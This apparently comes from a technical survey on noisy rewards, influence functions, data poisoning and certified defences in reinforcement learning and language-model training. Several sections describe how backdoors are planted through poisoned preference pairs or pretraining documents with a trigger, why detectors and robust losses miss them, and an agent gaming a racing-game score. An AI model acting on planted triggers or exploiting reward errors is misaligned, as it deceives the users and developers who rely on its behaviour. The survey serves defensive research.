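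Their forward correction needs only the false-fail rate. If that rate is 20%, a pass has a weight of 0.2 and a fail has a weight of −0.8. The weight of a correct answer then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If 10% of wrong answers pass, the weight of a wrong answer averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The forward correction also avoids dividing by a number that may be close to zero. When Cai and colleagues gave both methods inaccurate rates, the forward correction was hardly affected, while the backward one got worse when the rates were too high.

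A second grader can estimate the false-fail rate during training. Suppose a rule-based grader passes 40 of 100 answers and rejects 60. A small language model rechecks six of the rejected answers, chosen at random, and marks one correct. This suggests ten false fails among the 60, so the estimated rate is 10/(40 + 10) = 20%.

In tests with 10% false passes and 20% false fails added at random, both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training with correct rewards. Cai and colleagues also tried errors that depended on the answer's format, with 20% false passes and either 5% or 45% false fails. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without a correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

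Removing bias may not have caused these gains. With the random errors, the uncorrected rewards average 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, so they already favour the correct answer. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the average gradient, as Cai and colleagues note for updates without clipping, and scaling the rewards changes only its length. The uncorrected gradient therefore points in the right direction on average. The corrected versions also use a different baseline and scale from standard GRPO, and either change might explain part of the improvement.

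The next table gives average accuracies in per cent with real graders and no added errors. In the row "Rule-based with appeals", the small language model re-examines rejected answers and can overturn the rejection.

| Grader | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
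| Language model only | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rule-based with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based grader. Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, even though they are meant to rescue correct answers. The language model probably also passed some wrong answers, since training with it as the only grader gave much worse results than training with the rule-based grader.

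### How much noise can RLVR tolerate?

In 2025, several papers suggested that wrong grades hardly matter. In one of them, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on incorrect reference answers and found that its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was within 5% of that of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that many of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct.

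The dataset consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had not matched the reference answers. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one reference answer, and in other cases the grader rejected correct answers because they were formatted differently. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong answers, and excluded 16.4% of the data. Some excluded answers may have been wrong, because GPT-5 Pro makes mistakes, but that only makes the dataset smaller. In a final sample of 100 remaining answers, all were wrong.

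Training on the 12,769 remaining problems gave lower accuracy than training with correct answers, by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on the AIME competitions and 8.5% on the AMC competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each.

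The harm grew with the share of wrong answers, from a loss of 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Replacing the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 was even worse, leaving the model less accurate than before training. This is probably because responses rarely match such a number, and a single accidental match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87.

Zhu and Kang also tested five alternatives to GRPO when half the reference answers were wrong. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates. None of the five improved on GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with correct reference answers.

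This does not contradict the theory behind the correction, because the theory covers a different kind of error. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the reference answer is 15. The grader then fails every response that gives 12 and passes every response that gives 15. GRPO compares only responses to the same problem, so the group has no correct grades to offset the false ones, and sampling more responses does not help. The forward correction gives every pass one weight and every fail a lower one, so 15 still gets a higher weight than 12.

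The wrong reference answers were also mistakes the model had made before, so it could easily produce them again. It collected 149% more reward during training than it did with correct ones. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the wrong answers improved training.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for some models. They corrupted the labels of up to 90% of the training problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Qwen models still learned useful skills from noisy rewards in mathematics and science. But once half of the labels were wrong, performance deteriorated for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics.

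Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training before reinforcement learning, which for Qwen2.5-Math included an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. Llama reached a high training reward sooner, but often with reasoning that did not support its final answer, which suggests that it had memorised the labels. Its training reward was about the same however many labels were wrong.

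The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Type of error | Training problems | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Random errors in the grades of single responses | Mathematics | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Corrections nearly restore accuracy |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong reference answers, mostly the model's own mistakes | Mathematics, database queries | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics, five larger models for queries | Accuracy falls and corrections do not help |
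| Rahman and colleagues | Wrong labels for a share of the problems | Mathematics, science and graph puzzles that the model sometimes solves | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Depends on earlier training |

The base model cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Zhu and Kang also used a Qwen model with special training in mathematics. The two groups also made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared a model's performance with its performance before training, whereas Zhu and Kang compared it with that of a model trained on correct answers. A model can improve by 25 points with noisy labels and still be 5 points worse than it would have been with clean ones.

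Another finding by Rahman and colleagues helps explain why some models tolerate so much noise. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight correctly labelled problems raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, and at that stage of training, 2,048 problems gave no clear advantage. If a model needs so few examples to bring out skills it already has, a dataset with half its labels wrong may still contain more than enough correct ones. Llama gained only 10.8 points from eight problems.

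Preparing the model can therefore help more than changing the baseline. Rahman and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then learned successfully with noisy rewards, which it had not done before. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

Zhu and Kang found that cleaning the data also helps with human errors. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, models trained on the original examples were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate.

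## Can influence functions find harmful training data?

In Zhu and Kang's tests, correcting the data by hand helped more than correcting the loss, but nobody can check millions of records this way. A training-data influence estimate approximates how a trained model would change if one record were removed from its training data, so developers can first check the records with the largest estimated effects. Methods for finding flipped preferences instead rank pairs by the probability the model gives their labels. They may flag an improbable label that has little effect on the model's behaviour and miss an ordinary-looking record that has a large effect.

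### From Hampel's derivative to deleted records

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied Hampel's influence function to machine-learning models. Suppose the parameters θ minimise the average loss L over n records, and we give one record z an extra weight w. At the new minimum θ(w), the gradients cancel:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(w)) + w ∇L(z, θ(w)) = 0.

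Differentiating with respect to w and setting w to zero gives

H θ′(0) + ∇L(z) = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. As in Hampel's formula, the pull of one record is divided by the resistance of the rest. Removing z means setting w to −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test record t then changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

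If this number is negative, removing z should lower the test loss, so z is harmful. Because this result depends on the test record, that record has to be correct.

For a line through the origin, we can compare the estimate with the exact effect of removing a record. If the record has input x and residual u, and S is the sum of all squared inputs, the estimated change in the slope is −xu/S. The exact change is −xu/(S − x²), because removing the record also removes x² from the sum. The table uses the earlier regression, in which five records have inputs 1 to 5 and the true slope is 1, but someone has mistyped the last record.

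| Data | Fitted slope | Estimated slope after removal | Exact slope after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last response is 5000 instead of 5 | 455 | 207 | 1 |
| The same, with 100 copies of each correct record | 9.26 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Last input is 5000 instead of 5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The estimate is accurate when each record contributes only a small share of S. In the last row, the false record contributes nearly all of S, and the estimated change is too small by a factor of more than 800,000. The records with the most leverage can therefore look harmless.

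A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by approximating H⁻¹∇L(t) with repeated products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test record and then multiply the result by each training record's gradient. They tested the estimates on a logistic regression for the MNIST digits, using the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. The estimates closely matched the changes in the test image's loss when they removed each training image and retrained.

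### Comparing gradients with TracIn

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no Hessian. A gradient step on record z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a test record t by η ∇L(t)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over all the training steps that used z, and a positive total means that z helped lower the loss on t.

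The sign of a record's score can change during training. If the slope in the regression starts at 0, the false response of 5000 at first pulls it up towards the true value of 1, so the record's score is positive. Once the slope passes 1, the same pull is harmful. A score from a single moment in training can therefore be misleading.

TracIn also ignores how the other records limit the effect of changing one record. Koh and Liang show why this matters using a model that distinguishes ones from sevens. When they left out the Hessian, which accounts for this effect, every training image of a seven seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a seven. Many were in fact harmful, because the model treated them as so different from the test image that training on them made it less likely to classify that image as a seven.

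### Why the estimates fail for neural networks

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, and developers often stop training before it reaches any minimum. In a model with one parameter, negative curvature would reverse the sign of the estimate, so a harmful record would look helpful. Koh and Liang therefore use a convex approximation of the loss around the trained parameters.

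It is also unclear what the estimate should match. To check it on a small neural network, Koh and Liang removed a record and continued training from the existing parameters. A network trained from a new random start may differ for reasons unrelated to the removed record. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that influence calculations for neural networks often approximate something other than the effect of retraining without the record.

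In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates can find faulty demonstrations. They trained small networks to imitate 100 demonstrations in each of six simulated control tasks, with 5% to 20% of the demonstrations faulty. They measured the chance that a faulty demonstration gets a higher score than a good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The standard estimate scored 0.5 or less in 12 of the 24 settings. In seven settings, the averages and spreads over three runs are possible only if the ranking was nearly perfect in some runs and almost exactly reversed in others. A user who trusted a reversed ranking would delete good demonstrations and keep the faulty ones.

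Li and colleagues' own method combines three scores. One measures the effect on safety violations, another gives more weight to early time steps, and the third gives more weight to steps where the system amplifies disturbances. The combined score beat the standard estimate in 20 of the 24 settings in their table, although they report 18 in the text. It worked best when 5% or 10% of the demonstrations were faulty and less consistently at 15% and 20%.

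### Bad records that hide one another

Suppose the regression has two records, each with an input of 5000 and a response of 5. Removing either one changes the slope by less than a millionth, because the other keeps it near 0.001, but removing both raises it to 1. A ranking based on removing one record at a time would therefore list both as harmless, even if the regression were refitted exactly after each removal.

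Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 records form about 50 million pairs, and a poisoner can add more than two false records. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) proposes a second-order approximation for groups. Such an approximation can account for interactions between records, but it still starts from the contaminated fit, where the two false records in this example account for almost all of the curvature.

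### Influential records in policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses logged data to estimate how well an untried policy would perform. Hospitals need these estimates because they cannot test treatment policies freely on patients. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) calculate how much the estimated value would change if each transition were removed from the data. They derive exact formulas for value functions that are linear or average over similar records, so they do not have to refit the model for every transition.

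Removing a transition changes the estimates for similar states and actions, and Bellman targets carry the change back to earlier states. In the cart's log, which has 100 records for each room, removing the record with the false −1,000 raises the value of going right in room 1 from −0.08 to 8.1. Removing a correct record from room 3 lowers that value only to −0.16, so the false record is easy to spot.

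Gottesman and colleagues propose showing medical experts every transition whose influence exceeds a threshold. If the experts find an error, the analysts can remove the transition and repeat the evaluation, reject the evaluation, or limit its conclusions to patients whose estimates do not depend on that transition. Sometimes a sequence of transitions is influential because it leads to a rare high reward. Removing any one of them then has the same effect as removing them all, so the experts need to check only one. The data cannot support an evaluation if an influential transition leads to a state for which the log has no similar example of the action the new policy would choose.

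Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on a cancer simulator and, with clinicians, on intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The method revealed limitations in the evaluations, but the team cautions that an evaluation can still be wrong when no single transition has much influence.

The experts are needed because a large influence does not prove that a record is false. The −1,000 could be a real collision. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent to drive in a simulator, then replayed its training log without the updates from collisions, road departures and smaller hazards. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but the agent trained without those updates reached it from none. Some of the harm may come from having less data, because the replay left out 22% of the updates in the last stage of training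 and the study did not test leaving out as many ordinary ones. But an agent that kept the hazard updates with their penalties removed also never reached the goal.

### When removing a record changes later data

In online learning, removing a record can change the policy and therefore all the data the agent collects afterwards. Suppose the cart initially values both directions at 0, chooses the higher-valued one and goes left in a tie. It first goes left to the side door, where the reward should be 7, but the sensor records −1. The cart therefore goes right next, finds the main door and keeps going there.

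The false −1 helped the cart find the main door. If the cart had ignored that reward at the time, it would have gone left again, received 7 and never found the door, so its deliveries would be worth 7 instead of 8.1. Removing the −1 from the log and replaying the rest does not reveal this effect, because the cart still learns to go right.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls these two calculations replay and intervention and proves that they can have opposite signs even in a bandit with two actions and two rounds. In Rege's informal explanation, a zero reward steers the learner towards the better action, but under the paper's update rule a zero reward has no effect.

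A second theorem shows that we cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention from replay, even if we know the probability of every possible future log and the result of replaying each one. This is because two environments can have the same log probabilities and replay results but still respond differently to a changed learner.

Logged data are sufficient if the learner affects the future only through its actions. We can then reweight each logged sequence by the ratio of its actions' probabilities under the changed and the original policies. We need to know the learner's update rule and action probabilities, and the log must cover everything the changed policy might do. The method fails if the environment also responds to the learner in some other, unknown way. When the learning rate η is small and the policy keeps trying every action, the difference between replay and intervention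 is only of order η².

### Filtering one round of PPO

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of later data by treating each round of PPO separately. They score each record in a round's batch by multiplying its gradient by the gradient of a target that approximates the expected return. They then remove some of the records with negative scores before the update.

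In tests on six tasks, including simulated driving, walking and landing a spacecraft, the method needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance, and its final performance was higher on almost every task. Removing similar numbers of records at random was worse than removing none. The best share of records to remove varied between tasks, and the results are for the best setting on each. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of single records do not add up.

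On a small grid task, Hu and colleagues compared the records' advantages with more accurate estimates from many extra episodes. The most harmful records often had advantages with large errors or the wrong sign. But the target uses advantages from the same batch. At the start of a round, the target's gradient is the average policy gradient of the batch, so a record's score measures whether its gradient agrees with that average.

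The method therefore works only if errors don't dominate the average gradient. Suppose the policy has one parameter, 99 correct records each have a gradient of 1, and one false record has a gradient of −1,000. The average is −9.01, so each correct record scores −9.01 and the false one scores 9,010. The filter would remove correct records and keep the false one, unless another safeguard had already limited the false record's advantage.

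Hu and colleagues also used the filter to train a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. The filter removed about half of the responses in each round, and the model needed fewer than half as many rounds to surpass standard training. Training took about a quarter of the time.

### Following the effect over later rounds

A record's effect in one round can differ from its lasting effect. In a simulated spacecraft landing, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found records that looked harmful in their own round but helped the agent in the long run. Scoring each round separately also tended to overvalue records from late in an episode.

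RL-IF first calculates how removing a record from one update would change the parameters, then follows this change through later updates. In a model with one parameter, each later update multiplies the change by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. If ηh is 0.1, about 35% of the change remains after ten updates. Another term estimates how the changed policy affects the data collected later.

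To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained over two rounds with newly collected data and compared the predicted and actual effects. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These correlations are still low, although random variation in the new data would lower the correlation for even a perfect estimate. Leaving out the term for later data hardly changed the results. This is consistent with Rege's result for small learning rates, but two rounds are a short test.

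For filtering, Liu and colleagues use the simpler version without that term. They train normally for up to five rounds and estimate each record's effect on the resulting policy. They then remove the most harmful records, return to the starting policy and train again on the rest. The table shows how much data and time each method needs to match standard PPO, as a percentage of what standard PPO uses. The first method in each pair is Hu and colleagues' filter.

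| Task | Data, single round | Data, several rounds | Time, single round | Time, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

The new filter needed less data than the single-round filter on every task. Its time savings were smaller than its data savings because it trains twice, and on two tasks it was slower than standard PPO. In a similar toxicity test, it was more than three times as fast as standard training. Neither team added false records to the data, so these results show that filtering makes ordinary training more efficient but not that it can stop an attack.

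### Cleaning robot data

Robots often learn by imitating human demonstrations, but a successful demonstration can still teach a habit that fails later. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) score demonstrations by their effect on the robot's success. They run the trained robot several times and record each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). For each demonstration, they estimate how much it increased the probability of the actions in each run, multiply this by the run's result and average over the runs. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely get low scores.

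In one test, a robot arm had to push a bin under a shelf. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the arm slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up. The researchers then shifted the weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the robot failed every time. After they used the scores to choose the training data, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. In another test, the robot had learned to associate a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, even when another book lay on top. Choosing the data this way raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each rate comes from 25 runs.

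Filters based on demonstration quality did badly on the bin task. They rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations lower, even though these showed the method that still worked.

Removing data does not always help. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse, while on another, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. Users have to decide how many to remove, and scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. The method also ignores interactions between demonstrations, so it has no special protection against bad demonstrations that mask one another's effects.

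### How attackers can use influence

An attacker can also use influence estimates to choose which records to change. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, studied an attacker who wants to make a bad policy look good or a good one look bad. The attacker knows the data and the evaluation method, as under adaptive contamination, but can make only limited changes to a small share of the records. The attacker uses influence functions to find the records where such changes would most affect the policy's estimated value.

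Changing 3% to 5% of the observed states caused errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of an HIV treatment policy and more than 100% in a simulated driving task. A Huber loss does not limit the leverage of these changed states, because they are inputs.

Lobo and colleagues compared five evaluation methods. Two of the three most vulnerable methods use Bellman targets, which let errors spread. The third multiplies probability ratios over many steps, so small changes can compound into a very large weight. The two most resistant methods also use such ratios, but they divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. Lobo and colleagues suggest that this limits how much any one record can count.

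## Which attacks and errors get past robust estimators?

Influence-guided attacks change the existing records that matter most. An attacker can also invent a situation that never occurs in the correct data, so that no correct record contradicts the false ones. Suppose someone adds a few trips to the cart's log in which room 1 has a red sticker on the wall and turning left earns a reward of 50. A cart that sees the wall through a camera may treat "room 1 with a sticker" as a separate state. Every record of that state is false, so the median reward for turning left there is 50, even if the false records make up only 0.1% of the log. The cart then turns left whenever it sees the sticker and otherwise goes right as before.

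Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the sticker its trigger. The attacker has in effect created a rarely visited state and controls all its records.

### Triggers that leave average performance intact

Most guarantees for robust reinforcement learning concern the average return. In the example, the wrong turn lowers the return by 8.1 − 7 = 1.1. If the sticker hangs in room 1 on one trip in a hundred, the average return falls by only 0.011. A guarantee that the average loss is at most 0.1 still holds, even though the trigger works every time. In ordinary tests nobody shows the cart a sticker, so the measured loss is zero.

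In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine offline learning methods on three simulated robots and a driving task. They altered 10% of the records by combining a small change in the observation, the trigger, with a harmful action and a high reward. Without the trigger, the agents' performance was on average 3.4% lower than normal. When the trigger appeared for 20 time steps, 5% of the total, performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task, and none of the nine methods was immune.

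Limiting the influence of extreme rewards would probably not have helped. According to *UBA-ORL* (2026), a later study of such attacks, the false rewards lay at a high quantile of the dataset, so some correct rewards were just as high. Gong and colleagues also tested two detection methods, one that looks for clusters in the network's internal activity and one that, like SEVER, looks for a direction in which some records stand out. Both did badly, with average scores between 0.07 and 0.34 on the four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Further training on clean data raised performance under the trigger by at most 8.1%, probably because the clean data never showed the trigger.

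*UBA-ORL* also lists backdoors for online agents and Decision Transformers. One of them works through the simulator without changing the rewards, so a robust estimate of the rewards cannot stop it.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. When 0.5% of the preference pairs (about 210) were poisoned this way, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 75% to 44% on prompts with the secret word. On other prompts the model kept its accuracy, even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. If one test prompt in 200 contained the word, overall accuracy would be 74.8%, too small a drop to notice.

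A redescending preference loss might resist this attack, but the model may learn what the secret word means early in training, before the loss down-weights the false pairs.

The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the pairs for the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning. During this stage the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls only some of the prompts. Fewer mislabelled pairs were enough when training lasted longer or when the attack covered a single harmful topic.

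### When the fraction is tiny

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a fixed number of false records does not become less dangerous as the dataset grows, even though it makes up a smaller fraction of the data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents contained a trigger followed by random text, and the backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

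The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and did not work with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, so the poisoned share of their training text was 0.00016%, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

At a contamination fraction of 0.00016%, the usual error bound for a mean, σ√ε, is about 0.001σ. Yang and colleagues' bound for offline learning also implies that the effect of a fixed number of false records disappears as the log grows. Both results are correct, but they concern averages. Extra clean text does not dilute the backdoor much because it does not contain the trigger. In the cart's log, all the records with a sticker are false, however many correct trips it also contains.

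Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. When they put many poisoned examples in each batch, so that fewer updates used them, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

Their main experiments were on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, not on reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. Rando and Tramèr varied the share of false preference pairs but not the size of the dataset, so their 5% threshold could equally be a threshold of about 2,100 pairs.

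The backdoors in these pretraining tests were also simple. A filter for unreadable text might catch documents full of gibberish, but it would miss a second backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which makes the model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive later safety training.

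### Errors that most of the data share

Robust estimators rely on most records being correct to recover the true value. Suppose the counter at the side door registers every delivery twice, so each record shows a reward of 14 instead of 7. The records all agree, so none looks suspicious. The mean, the median, the Huber estimate and the biweight all give 14, and the cart turns left.

A reward that measures the wrong thing has the same effect even when every sensor works. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention an agent that earned a high score in a racing game without completing the course. The score was recorded accurately but was a poor measure of racing. The wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's tests caused the same problem on a small scale, because every grade for a given question relied on the same mistake.

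Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/original probability) over the new model's responses. This penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

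Suppose the score is the true value of a response plus an error, and under the original model the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. A new model could behave the same way except that one response in 100,000 has an error above one million. This adds at least 10 to the average score. The original probability of such an error is 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL divergence from the original model is only about 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³), or 0.0003. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

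The true value of the responses hardly changes, because the new model behaves like the old one 99.999% of the time. The model can raise its score without limit by moving further into the tail, while its divergence from the old model approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one on a chatbot's responses and the other on random strings of text, and both sets of scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found nothing comparable to the example above. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

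Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee better responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps improving responses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. They think independence probably fails in practice, because the features that produce a large error may also make a response worse.

### Why bounded influence does not limit optimisation

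A robust loss limits how far one false record can move a reward model during training, but not how often a language model later exploits the errors that remain. In estimation, the dataset determines how common an error is, but a language model optimised against the reward model can make a rare error common. Suppose the reward model scores 999 of 1,000 possible responses correctly and overrates the last one by 10. For responses chosen at random, the average error is 0.01. If the overrated response has the highest score and the language model learns to always give it, the average error becomes 10.

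Clipping the advantages makes each step towards an overrated response smaller, but later steps still go in the same direction. Clipping the scores to the range of good responses removes the overrated response's lead but leaves it tied with the best ones.

A bounded reward rules out the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but it can introduce an error when extreme rewards are real. In their example, an agent that trades stocks has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its designers clip the profits.

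### Voting among separately trained policies

Some defences limit how much of the learner each false record can affect, rather than trying to estimate anything accurately from contaminated data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the logged episodes into separate subsets, trains one policy on each and lets the policies vote on every action. An episode's subset depends only on its own content, so changing one episode does not move the others.

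Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote for right and 15 for left. Adding or deleting an episode affects one policy and can change the margin by up to 2, so right still wins by at least 26 to 24 after nine such changes. Replacing an episode can affect two policies, because the new one may belong to a different subset, so the vote is guaranteed to withstand only four replacements. This guarantee holds whatever the false episodes look like.

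The certificate also covers backdoors, because it applies separately to each state, including states with a trigger. But with 50 policies, it can never cover more than 25 changes, even if all the policies agree. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the largest certificates covered 0.02% of the episodes in the Atari game Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. An attack on 10% of the episodes would reach every subset. Guaranteeing a vote against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 500 language models, each trained on a small part of the data. A reward error shared by all the records would affect every policy, so the vote would not correct it.

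Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum total reward by searching through every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. This requires a deterministic environment and discrete actions, and the search grows so quickly that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

Voting lowers performance in some tasks because each policy is trained on less data. With 50 policies, the average score fell from 12.0 to 11.0 in Freeway and from 98 to 60 in Breakout, although Breakout scores varied widely between runs. Performance did not fall in a driving simulator. Training the 50 Atari policies took about 50 times the computation of training one, because each trained for as long as a single policy normally would.

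Wu and colleagues also came close to testing voting together with a robust loss. They trained the policies with ordinary DQN, with Dabney and colleagues' quantile method, and with C51, which learns a probability for each bin of possible returns. The quantile method and C51 usually gave larger certificates than DQN. The certificate depends only on the votes, so the benefit must come from closer agreement between the policies. In federated learning, Fang and colleagues combined voting with robust aggregation and needed both.

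### Adding noise to the training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether a person's record is in a dataset. It adds random noise to every training update, so that changing a few records can only slightly change the probability of learning any particular policy. If false records can at most double or halve the probability of every outcome, they can at most halve the expected return, provided returns are never negative. The defence also works with continuous actions and random environments.

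The table gives results for DQN. "Changes tolerated" is the average number of episodes that an attacker could alter without changing the chosen action. The noise levels differ between the games.

| Training | Freeway, score | Freeway, changes tolerated | Breakout, score | Breakout, changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | none certified | 385 | none certified |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 33 | 367 | 3 |
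| Medium noise | 16.6 | 59 | 321 | 8 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102 | 268 | 17 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10 | 326 | 7 |

At about the same score as COPA, the noisy version tolerates nearly six times as many changes in Freeway but hardly more in Breakout.

Liu and colleagues also report that an agent playing Freeway is certified to keep at least half of its return with 7.17% of the episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate the improvement. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has only 976 episodes, and 0.008% of that is less than one episode, so the COPA figure presumably refers to Wu and colleagues' dataset of 121,892 episodes. In that case the certificates cover about 70 and 10 episodes, a sevenfold difference instead of a nine-hundredfold one.

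C51 did worse than DQN with this defence in most tests. At the highest noise level in Breakout, its score fell from 389 to 103. Liu and colleagues also reran COPA and found slightly smaller certificates with C51 than with DQN, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result. So a loss that makes policies agree in one experiment may not do so in another.

### Planning around a known kind of attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change every reward but assume the attacker makes the smallest change needed for a chosen policy to outperform all others by a certain margin.

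Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, with a true reward of 9, and action B, with a true reward of 4.9. An attacker wants B's reward to appear 0.1 higher than A's. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, lowers A's reward from 9 to 6.9 and raises B's from 4.9 to 7. An agent that trusts these altered rewards chooses B and earns 4.9.

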